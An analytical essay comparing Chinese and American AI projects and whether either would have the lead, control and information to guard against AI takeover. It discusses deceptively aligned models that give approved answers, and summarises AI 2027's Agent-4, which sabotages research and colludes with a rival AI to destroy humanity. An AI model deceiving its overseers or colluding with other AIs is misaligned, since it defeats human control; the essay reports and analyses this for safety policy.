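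Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out practical aims: avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Sharing testing methods would help most against takeover. The US and China could compare how they look for deception without revealing how they train their models.

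When Xi and Trump met on 19 November, Xi urged both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The next day, Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", although he had previously argued that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

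The most specific result concerned weapons. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, though VOA points out that no written statement from the talks mentions it. The agreement would go further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden on AI and nuclear weapons, cited in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), but it would not apply to a model inside a company's own data centre.

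Neither government has offered to give up any of its position in the race. Three days before the meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

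## A leading project under Chinese state control

OscarD's hope that a Chinese lead might leave more room for safety depends on a guess that Beijing would by then have centralized control of its AI developers. In late 2026, China is still some way from that. In *Built and Owned* (2026), WireScreen, which sells ownership data, traced the shareholders of DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Z.ai, five leading start-ups. None began as a state company. They compete with one another and with Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei, which all have their own frontier models.

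Public money mostly reaches the start-ups through funds. Moonshot's share register lists no government bodies, but WireScreen traced the funds it does list to 18 such bodies, which together hold 18.1 per cent of Moonshot's Beijing company. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relays a report that state investors supplied about 27 per cent of the 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2 per cent of the first. But according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, the new investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3 per cent of the company, and they have no votes. If they all paid the same price, the state investors' shares in that round amount to less than 5 per cent of DeepSeek. The only outside investor with a vote is a national AI fund from the first round, which held 0.28 per cent in August.

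Beijing has other ways to influence AI companies. Chinese law provides for Communist Party organisations inside companies, including private ones. Sayari, another data vendor, reports that "golden shares" of about 1 per cent in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent let the state veto decisions and place Party personnel in governance roles. The government also influences which chips developers can buy. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to favour Chinese chipmakers after Washington relaxed its export rules for the chip. The Decoder reports that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, screen potential investors before they can meet the company's managers.

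The state has also tightened its control over the people who build the models. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* describes a rule requiring leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before they travel abroad. Beijing used to reserve such limits for people like nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. According to the Taiwanese site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the spouses and children of some executives now need approval too, even for a short holiday.

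Officials can use these powers to block a sale, a trip or a shipment of chips. To run a project, they would also have to decide what to train, how much compute to devote to safety and when to stop, and there is little sign that they make those decisions at DeepSeek or its rivals. The closest thing to a new national AI enterprise is China National Data Group, a centrally run company launched in October 2026. It will gather and sell data, according to The News' *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*, but it doesn't develop models.

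### A party that fears rivals

Much of the argument that a state project would be careful comes from Victor Shih, a political scientist at UC San Diego who studies the Chinese elite. In *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shih cited a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body. Shih paraphrased Ding as saying that China should not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are. Ding ran the office of the Party's cybersecurity commission, and Patel expected any large state AI effort to come under him.

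Shih found this very different from the American approach, in which nearly every company invests as fast as it can. He thinks the Party fears that someone, outside China or even inside the Party, will use AI to usurp its power, and therefore wants a way to stop everything.

Shih expects the Party to want someone in every agency and company that uses advanced AI who can shut it down. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has such a person or team, which he infers from the big Chinese internet companies, because he says they all have one. When Patel asked what would make them shut down an AI, Shih gave the example of one that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could control it.

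The June 2026 essay disputing OscarD's claim builds on this interview. It argues that if a company created the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre, a party preoccupied with power would naturally see the threat of an invasion. On this view, people who think worse of the Party's motives have more reason to trust it to stop a rogue AI.

The essay goes further than Shih did by supposing that the Party plans to station officials in companies to watch for AI that resists correction. Shih described people who would watch for subversive content and could shut a model down. Anyone can see such content on a screen, but a misaligned model might produce nothing suspicious until nobody could stop it. The power to shut a model down would still be useful against one with the wrong goals, but whoever held that power would first need to know about those goals, and neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai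 has published a test that would reveal them.

The Party's love of power also gives it a reason to hurry. Shih says Xi cares a lot about technology, but only because he wants to win the competition with the United States. Patel pointed out that DeepSeek's success in 2025 had made Chinese officials and companies enthusiastic rather than wary, and Shih agreed that the government would give the company money and help it find chips. An AI that made surveillance cheaper and the army stronger would add to the Party's power for as long as it obeyed. Self-preservation therefore gives the leaders a reason to be cautious about misalignment only if they believe the AI might disobey.

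In Shih's account of China's long Zero-COVID policy, expert advice has plenty of ways to reach the leadership, but the Party rejects good policies that would reduce its power, for example by making scientists more independent, even when it would survive politically. It would rather accept deaths or a few years of slow growth. A leadership like that might well accept a long pause in AI development, but it would be much less willing to let independent scientists overrule the project. That is a problem because a model's developers are badly placed to be the only judges of whether it is safe.

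### One project instead of many

State control might also help because a single project would have no domestic competitor that could overtake it. The time gained depends on how close foreign competitors are. Suppose the best Chinese company is two months ahead of the next Chinese company and six months ahead of the best American one. It can pause for two months before anyone catches up. If Beijing merges all the Chinese developers, the merged project can pause for six. But if the Americans are only two weeks behind, the merger gains no time, because they would catch up before the next Chinese company could. OscarD expects any Chinese lead to be narrow. If so, he is right to call this benefit relatively weak.

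Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives other reasons to doubt the same idea as applied to the West. Teams inside one project may still race each other. A government can restrain several companies by regulation without merging them, and the Chinese government has already held back a whole industry's chatbots. Competition can also raise safety standards. If Z.ai delays a release for safety reasons, people can ask why DeepSeek doesn't, but a single national project would face no such comparison with a domestic competitor.

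The project's managers might also hurry even without a rival. According to Shih, Xi purges senior officials whom he sees as stalling on his policies. A director ordered to beat the Americans would have good reason to fear asking for six more months of testing.

A merger could speed up development as well. Patel asked Shih how the government might give DeepSeek every chip Huawei makes, along with land and energy for data centres. Shih thought the cybersecurity commission could coordinate this but would have to share power with the officials responsible for investment, unless Xi put Ding in charge of everything. A project with that much compute could run far more safety tests than any Chinese company does today. It could also train much larger models, and its leaders would decide how to divide the compute between testing and training.

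Having fewer projects also means fewer chances for a careless developer to build a misaligned system. Today, the least cautious of a dozen Chinese developers can take risks whatever the others do. A state project would replace them all with one set of managers, which is an improvement only if those managers are careful. Shih thinks it matters a good deal who they are. He puts Ding in the top quarter of the Politburo for the job, although Ding's technical training is in metal forging and nobody seems to know why Xi trusts him so much. Shih is less impressed by other trusted officials, such as He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of finance, who he says started an enormous property bubble in Tianjin.

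### Would bad news reach the leaders?

The final decision to stop a state project would be Xi's, and Shih's account of how he makes decisions is worrying. Members of the Standing Committee used to debate policy as nominal equals and sometimes overruled the Party leader. Xi has moved most decisions into smaller groups that he heads, where nearly everyone else ranks below him. He gets a briefing book with the policy options before a meeting, and no one at the meeting argues with his choice. If the managers of an AI project left a failed test out of the briefing book, probably no one at the meeting would raise it.

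Xi does hear from experts. Professors who lecture to the Politburo face unscripted questions, and Shih thinks Xi is probably better prepared than American leaders because Chinese experts talk to the leadership so often. But these professors can only answer questions about a secret model if the project has shared its results.

The June 2026 essay cites Chernobyl as a reason to doubt that officials stationed in companies would be effective. It predicts that an official in an authoritarian state who notices a problem will ignore it or fix it superficially, because nobody wants a reputation as a troublemaker. The Soviet reactor's history supports this. Engineers had known since 1983 that the emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reactor's power, but no one made sure that the operators at Chernobyl understood the danger. In April 1986 they pressed the shutdown button at the end of a badly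 run test, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The people responsible for shutting down DeepSeek's AI could be just as badly informed about their own shutdown mechanism. Still, Chernobyl was one accident in a different country forty years ago, so we can't infer from it how often Chinese officials hide bad news today. The essay also raises the possibility that such expectations of authoritarian states are jingoistic.

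The first weeks of COVID-19 are a closer comparison. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. When a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local officials obstructed those reports, and the police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. On 20 January 2020, the authorities confirmed that the virus was spreading between people, and three days later they locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

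The COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan showed that an official reporting channel can fail when local officials are afraid to report bad news, and that Beijing can act drastically once it decides to. The leaders may have known enough to act earlier and waited anyway, though, since Xi later said that he had given instructions about the outbreak on 7 January 2020. An AI project would also differ from the Wuhan case in two ways. A national project would have fewer layers of officials between its laboratory and the leadership than a Wuhan hospital had. But patients kept arriving at the hospitals whatever officials reported, while a misaligned model might give no further sign of the problem after the first bad test.

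An engineer whose managers ignored such a test would have to raise it privately with more senior people, which works only if one of them wants to listen. The June 2026 essay calls this speaking "up" rather than "out". Going public would be dangerous. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies ask top researchers to surrender their passports because their work may involve state or commercial secrets. A failed safety test could easily count as such a secret. Without a passport, a researcher can't go abroad to publish the result safely, and may also have family in China to consider.

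The travel limits would also make it harder for the project to learn from outsiders. Most Chinese researchers who study loss of control work at universities, and many of the world's specialists are abroad. A secret project could recruit some of the Chinese researchers, but they could then no longer discuss its models with the outsiders best able to spot the recruits' mistakes.

### A model that says the right things

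Even well-informed leaders might mistake a model that looks obedient for an aligned one. Chinese regulators already judge chatbots largely by their answers, and a model that always gave the approved answer about Taiwan could seem loyal. A deceptively aligned model would give the same answer, because it would have learned what its examiners wanted.

Shih's account is somewhat reassuring on this point. When Patel suggested that developers could simply teach an AI what not to say, Shih replied that the Party would still want a person to check the output. Officials who distrust a model's training are less likely to be misled by acceptable answers. But they would also have to question what the model is trying to do, which they can't learn by reading its answers more carefully.

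The June 2026 essay looked for evidence to support the worry that censorship makes the problem worse by training models to lie, and found none. In one study, older models played a hidden-role game, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 deceived the other players better than GPT-4o, which did better than every Chinese model. In a more recent comparison of open models, Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, 14.5 per cent, while two small OpenAI models scored 47 and 59 per cent. These are a few tests of particular models, and none shows what would happen with a much more capable one.

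The essay's writer also cites an audit of DeepSeek in the comments. The auditors found that the model's reasoning contained politically sensitive material that its answers omitted or reworded. The writer calls this censorship rather than deception and compares it to an American model refusing to explain how to make illegal drugs. But a developer trying to catch a misaligned model needs the model's reasoning to match what it says and does, and training a model to censor its answers makes them diverge.

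### An American state project

Most of these problems come from secrecy and central control, so an American state project would share many of them. Some people in the United States have proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the secret programme that built the atomic bomb. OscarD is partly comparing a Chinese state project with American companies, and some of the difference would disappear if the US government took over AI development too.

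Secret state control would reduce outside scrutiny of AI projects more in the United States than in China. A classified American project could shut out inspectors such as METR, or let them in and keep their findings secret. Chinese developers have published so little about dangerous capabilities that outsiders have much less to criticize in the first place.

An American engineer who leaked a classified test result could also go to prison. But the engineer could take the warning to members of Congress from the opposing party, and an American newspaper would probably publish a leak that a Chinese newspaper would be afraid to print. These protections are an American advantage, although they work slowly and depend on someone willing to risk a career. An American project manager under orders to beat China would have much the same reason as a Chinese one to play down a bad result. American officials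 could also mistake obedience for alignment, especially if the model did everything their generals asked.

Merging a country's AI developers would probably gain more time for an American leader than for a Chinese one. A merged American project could use its whole lead over China instead of only its shorter lead over domestic rivals. A Chinese project with a narrow lead over the Americans would gain little or no time from merging.

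Forethought warns that centralising Western AI development in one project might make the United States less likely to pause for safety at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. Stopping the project would be politically harder if the government had justified it as a way to beat China. Forethought finds it very unclear whether such a project would be better overall, and tentatively guesses that it would be worse because it would concentrate power.

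The Party's fear of rivals has no close American equivalent. An American president expects to leave office within eight years, and so has less reason than the Party's leaders to see a powerful AI as a threat to their rule. If that fear makes leaders careful about misaligned AI, it is a reason to expect a Chinese project to put more effort into preventing AI takeover than an American one would.

### Belief and warnings

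The effect of central control depends first on whether the leaders believe that an AI could turn against them without a human enemy behind it. If they do, a state project could stop faster than a group of competing companies, because one order would be enough. If they don't, central control takes the decision away from other people who might have insisted on stopping. Xi's call in July 2026 for measures against loss of control is some evidence that they believe this, but it is ambiguous, and Shih's interview is mostly about the fear of human enemies.

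The project's effort to prevent a takeover would also depend on whether warnings reach the country's leaders. Leaders who believed in the risk but heard only good news might be more dangerous than sceptical ones, because they would trust the project's safety measures and let it go faster. Warnings would be more likely to reach them if the people who tested the models reported to someone other than the project's director and could deliver bad news without losing their jobs. Neither government has set up a state project, so there are no such arrangements to examine yet.

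Warnings about misaligned AI would be more likely to reach leaders who believed in the danger, particularly in China, where officials pay close attention to what Xi wants. As long as he seems to care more about beating the Americans, officials have good reason to keep quiet about a failed test. If he made it clear that he feared misaligned AI more than losing, reporting one would be doing what he asked.

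## The size of the lead and the AI 2027 scenario

Leaders who learned that their AI had failed a safety test, and believed the result, would still need time to respond. A lead gives them that time. A project six months ahead could pause development and work on safety for up to six months before its rival overtook it. If it instead continued at half speed, it would lose half a month of its lead each month, so the lead would last a year.

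Real pauses would be more complicated. Followers get some of their progress from the leader, for example by distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). If the leader kept its best model to itself during the pause, followers would lose that help and take longer to catch up. But they might also find out about the pause and spend more to try to get ahead, a response that formal race models are meant to capture.

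### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that two American models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index in November 2026.

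The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), got a similar result by a different method. It modelled each AI model as having an ability θ and each benchmark task as having a difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had about the same estimated ability as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

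On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was about as good as American models that were two months old. The choice of tests therefore changed the estimated gap by six months. CAISI's figure is probably better, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers couldn't have trained on.

Two other figures measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but these figures don't reliably measure China's distance from the frontier. They leave out any Chinese model whose developer keeps the weights private, and an American company could shrink the gap by publishing its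 own weights. If more Chinese companies keep their weights private, as Z.ai has started to do, the gap between open and closed models could grow even while China catches up.

Some comparisons show almost no American lead. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's AI Index reported that the gap "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, traces that number to Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. Anthropic's model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. This difference in score doesn't convert into months of lead. People who compare two pleasant answers may also miss a large difference in what the models can do on a hard task.

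How Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, compares with the best American models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best available models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see. A week later, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found K3 behind the best American models but did not estimate the gap in months. In 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models reached between 28 and 29.

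More recent estimates are close to Epoch's average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China six and a half months behind in late 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Ahmed thinks the gap could grow to nine months as Washington tightens its rules on chips and distillation.

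For publicly available models, six to eight months therefore seems a fair summary of the gap. None of these figures covers unreleased models. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have something very good in private. American companies also use models internally before releasing them, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the public one.

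### Why a Chinese lead would probably be narrow

OscarD expects any Chinese lead to be narrow because the United States is ahead now. Suppose our uncertainty about the size of the American lead when AI becomes capable of takeover follows a normal distribution with a mean of four months and a standard deviation of four months. There is then a 16 per cent chance that the lead is below zero, meaning that China is ahead. The assumed mean is lower than most measurements of the lead, which makes a Chinese lead more likely in this calculation.

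In those cases China is ahead by 2.1 months on average. When the United States leads, it is ahead by an average of 5.2 months. If m is the mean and s the standard deviation, China's average lead is s × φ(m/s) / Φ(−m/s) − m, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The next table repeats the calculation with more uncertainty and then with a larger expected lead.

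| Expected US lead (months) | Standard deviation | Chance that China leads | Average Chinese lead | Average US lead | Chinese leads longer than six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16% | 2.1 | 5.2 | 4% |
| 4 | 8 | 31% | 5.1 | 8.1 | 34% |
| 8 | 4 | 2% | 1.5 | 8.2 | 1% |

Most Chinese leads would be short. In the first row of the table, China is expected to be four months behind, so it would have to do ten months better than expected to lead by six. If the leader used a quarter of its lead for a pause, the pause would last about 16 days for a Chinese leader and 39 days for an American one.

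The second row supports OscarD's argument less well. With twice the uncertainty, the average Chinese lead is about as long as the average American lead in the first row, and a third of Chinese leads last more than six months. An American leader would still have three months more on average. But someone who is very uncertain about the next few years can't be confident that a Chinese leader would have no time for safety.

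The calculation describes one moment, but a lead can grow. If China gained four months on the United States every year, it would close a four-month gap in one year and be four months ahead a year later. The size of China's lead when the dangerous systems arrived would then depend on how long before that it had overtaken the United States.

Another reason to expect a narrow Chinese lead is that the United States has far more computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that it has roughly 16 times as much as China for AI. If a Chinese company got ahead through a new method, American companies could copy the method and apply it with far more chips. China would also lose the benefit of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that 16 times the compute should be worth a lead of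 about 13 months, and that distillation lets China make up about half of that. A Chinese company in the lead would have no better model to distil from, and American companies could start distilling from its models.

### What would produce a wide Chinese lead

A bell curve suits an outcome that depends on many small causes. A single large event could put China well ahead.

The most important is a change in the supply of chips, which would have to be large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But American policy could change this quickly. In Institute for Progress projections cited by Astral Codex Ten, allowing companies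 to sell better chips to China would cut the American advantage in compute from 10 to 30 times to about two. In the projection with the most aggressive exports, China ends up with more compute than the United States. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, could also change the two countries' relative access to compute, though American companies would keep the chips they already had.

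China could also take the lead gradually. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means staying one or two years behind on models, spending about ten years catching up in chip production, and meanwhile trying to win in applications such as robots and factories. If the plan worked, China might take the lead in the 2030s and have the chips to extend it. The same essay equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, so a Chinese advantage of that size could give a Chinese project more time for safety than an American leader has now.

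Theft by itself is less likely to produce a wide lead. Copying the weights of the best American model would bring China level with the United States. To pull ahead, China would then have to improve the stolen model faster than the Americans improved the original, and the side with more chips has the advantage there. Theft matters more if China also has more chips or if American AI development slows.

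A long American pause could give China a wide lead without any Chinese breakthrough. If China were six months behind and the Americans stopped for 18 months, China could end up a year ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who warns that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead. But the Americans would still have their chips when the pause ended, and might catch up in much less than a year.

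In any of these cases, OscarD's argument from racing would be much weaker. A Chinese project a year ahead could pause for a long time without losing its lead, and whether it did would depend on what its leaders believed and how they ran the project.

### What the two projects do in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is largely about a small American lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario with four co-authors in April 2025. In 2026, the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. The Chinese government then pools the country's researchers and chips in one national effort around DeepCent, and early in 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of an OpenBrain model. By October, OpenBrain is only about two months ahead.

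Its researchers now find inconclusive evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned and has been sabotaging their work. A committee of company and government leaders has to choose between continuing to use Agent-4 and slowing down, which could end America's lead. AI 2027 has a separate ending for each choice.

In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to any human. OpenBrain uses its entire two-month lead to improve capability. DeepCent also races and ends up with a misaligned AI. The American and Chinese AIs eventually make a deal with each other, disguised as a peace agreement, and then wipe out humanity.

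In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to restrict Agent-4. Researchers catch it deceiving them, shut it down and go back to older models. With the help of outside experts, they build new systems whose reasoning people can read. This uses up much of the lead, so the US government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors to stop it falling behind. DeepCent faces the same choice some months later but, because it has no lead, does only token safety work. Its AI turns out to be misaligned and bargains with the American one at China's expense. The Americans keep control of their AI, although this gives a very small group enormous power.

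DeepCent doesn't lead in either ending. AI 2027 depicts it as careless because it is behind, which is the gap effect, and a trailing American company would face the same pressure. The scenario therefore doesn't show what a leading Chinese project would do. It does include something like the structure effect, but on the American side, where pooling the country's compute makes the slowdown possible.

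The Americans also have the same two-month lead in both endings of AI 2027. They use that time for safety in only one ending, because a committee votes differently in the two.

AI 2027 is fiction, and it assumes that a few months of good work would be enough to align the new systems. If alignment had taken three years, the slowdown ending would have failed too. The authors said they were not recommending that ending as a plan. In April 2025, most of them already thought events would probably take somewhat longer than in the story, and they have since revised their forecasts more than once, at first towards 2030. A later date wouldn't change the argument about leads, but it would give China more time to solve its chip problem.

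### How much safety a short lead could pay for

Ryan Greenblatt estimated that spending 5 per cent more than commercial interest would justify might still leave a 50 per cent chance of takeover. A participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* thinks *AI 2027* assumes something like this.

If that 5 per cent took the form of delay, it would be about 18 days in a year. The average Chinese lead in the first row of the table, 2.1 months, is more than three times as long. So if Greenblatt is right, even a narrow lead would leave time for the first improvements, which take the fewest resources, and the main question would be whether a Chinese leader wanted to make them. That would make the developer effect more important and the gap effect less so. Resources are not quite equivalent to time, though, because some safety research has to happen in sequence and extra compute can't always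 speed it up.

A 50 per cent chance of AI takeover would still be appalling, and someone in the thread asked Greenblatt what it would take to bring the risk down to 25, 10 or 1 per cent. The value of a wide lead depends on the answer, because later reductions may take many months, compared with days for the first, as Greenblatt's ranking of plans suggests. A summary of the ranking puts the takeover risk at 75 per cent when hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort and 7 per cent under the best plan, which might allow ten years for the work. No country has a ten-year lead. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that any realistic national lead could provide time for only part of the reduction.

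### Leads that nobody spends

Greenblatt estimates what extra effort would achieve if a developer made it. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, doubts that American leaders would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. Several people she met on a trip to Washington told her that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could be comfortable with slower progress. When she asked how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's essay doesn't give a number either. He wants the lead to be as large as possible, to give democracies "breathing room".

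Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep saying that China is catching up or even winning. When the benchmarks favour America, these people cite such things as China's electricity, engineers or data instead. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into useful computing. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Qian thinks the anxiety about China has little to do with the measured gap, so a wider gap may not end it, and "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

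She may be too pessimistic, since companies can slow down for reasons of their own, and the behaviour of American leaders in 2026 is better evidence than conversations in Washington. But her objection applies to both countries. A Chinese leader facing a rival with 16 times its computing power would have much more reason to feel insecure, and might be even less willing to stop. If American leaders won't pause with a lead of six or twelve months, the extra three months the calculation gives them would do nothing to prevent a takeover.

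## Race models and an experiment on being ahead or behind

If the leader slows down, a follower may drop its own precautions to overtake it, and a leader that expects this will be less willing to slow down. Race models capture this by assuming that each competitor makes its best choice given what the others do. We can use them to work out how much caution a lead of a given size allows and what else a leader's caution depends on, but not to learn what Chinese or American developers believe.

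### How a gap turns into safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a model that several later ones build on. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

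A team values building a safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader's is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can still win by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is also the follower's expected value, since it values a safe win at 1. If it stays behind, its expected value is (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI is safe with probability s and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e. The follower therefore does better by overtaking only if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

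The leader can raise its safety to Δ/e without tempting the follower to overtake. Above that level, the follower would undercut the leader, the leader would respond by cutting its own safety, and this would continue until the leader's safety reached Δ/e. The leader's safety is therefore the smaller of 1 and Δ/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses it as the starting point for another model.

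With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. At that level, the follower's expected utility is 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower would overtake with a safety of about 0.3, since that would give it about 0.3 rather than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. Halving the gap to 0.1 halves the leader's safety to 0.2. Because the two teams have the same values and information, this drop isolates the effect of the gap.

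The gap and safety are measured on the same scale, so a gap of 1 is a lead as long as complete safety takes. If complete safety took ten months, a gap of 0.2 would be a lead of two months, and a safety of 0.4 would be four months of precautions. The leader can take precautions for twice as long as its lead because the follower also spends about two months on them. The follower would take no precautions only if its enmity were 1, and the leader could then take precautions for no longer than its lead. Anyone who treats the lead as the upper limit on a pause is assuming that the follower takes no precautions.

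In the model, the last month of precautions also adds as much safety as the first. If Greenblatt is right that the first few per cent of extra effort would achieve a great deal, a short lead allows more safety than the formula implies. But if complete safety takes ten years, which is how long his most cautious plan might take, the formula gives a safety of about 0.03 for a two-month lead and an enmity of 0.5.

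### American hostility and a Chinese leader

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, though they mention in a footnote that it could differ between teams. The derivation uses only the follower's enmity, because only the follower has to decide whether to overtake. The leader's enmity makes no difference as long as it lies between 0 and 1, because the leader would then rather win with safety s than let the follower win with the lower safety s − Δ.

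A Chinese leader's safety level would therefore depend on how much Americans mind a Chinese victory. Suppose American enmity is 0.8, Chinese enmity is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 in either case. An American leader would choose a safety level of 0.4 and a Chinese leader only 0.25. OscarD's claim would then hold because of American enmity, even though the leads were equal and Chinese developers cared about takeover as much as American ones.

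This is neither a gap effect nor a developer effect. Nobody has measured either country's enmity, and if the Chinese minded an American victory more than Americans minded a Chinese one, a Chinese leader would have less reason to rush than an American one. But Americans who say that a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as AI takeover are describing an enmity close to 1. If they acted on it as followers, they would be part of the reason a Chinese leader rushed.

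A leader can counter this by making its victory less threatening. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which companies promise to give away part of any enormous AI profits. With the same gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner might be required to give half the prize to causes that both teams mind only a fifth as much as a disaster. The follower would then lose less by coming second, and the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.72. An equivalent promise between China and the United States would be hard to believe, because a country with superintelligence might be able to ignore it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with companies.

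In *Racing to the Precipice*, the more capable team always wins when capabilities are public. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead gives each country a probability of winning. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose between a moratorium and a race, and racing against a rival that has paused multiplies a country's odds of winning by a constant. For example, if that constant is about 2.7 and the frontrunner would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if both paused, the frontrunner would gain 6 points by racing alone. The laggard would gain 13 points by racing alone, going from 10 to 23 per cent. If the two countries were level, either would gain 23 points by racing alone. In this model, the temptation to race is greatest when the contest is close, and when one country has a clear lead, the temptation is greater for the country behind.

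Neither model contains a developer effect, because the competitors differ only in capability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is explicitly about the United States and China, also treats the two countries as identical and leaves differences in safety investment to later work.

### What competitors know about each other

Both countries learn how close the race is from measurements such as Epoch AI's index and CAISI's tests. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that this kind of information can make a race more dangerous. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is high, skill affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does. The next table applies their formulas with μ = 2 and an enmity of 1.

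| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

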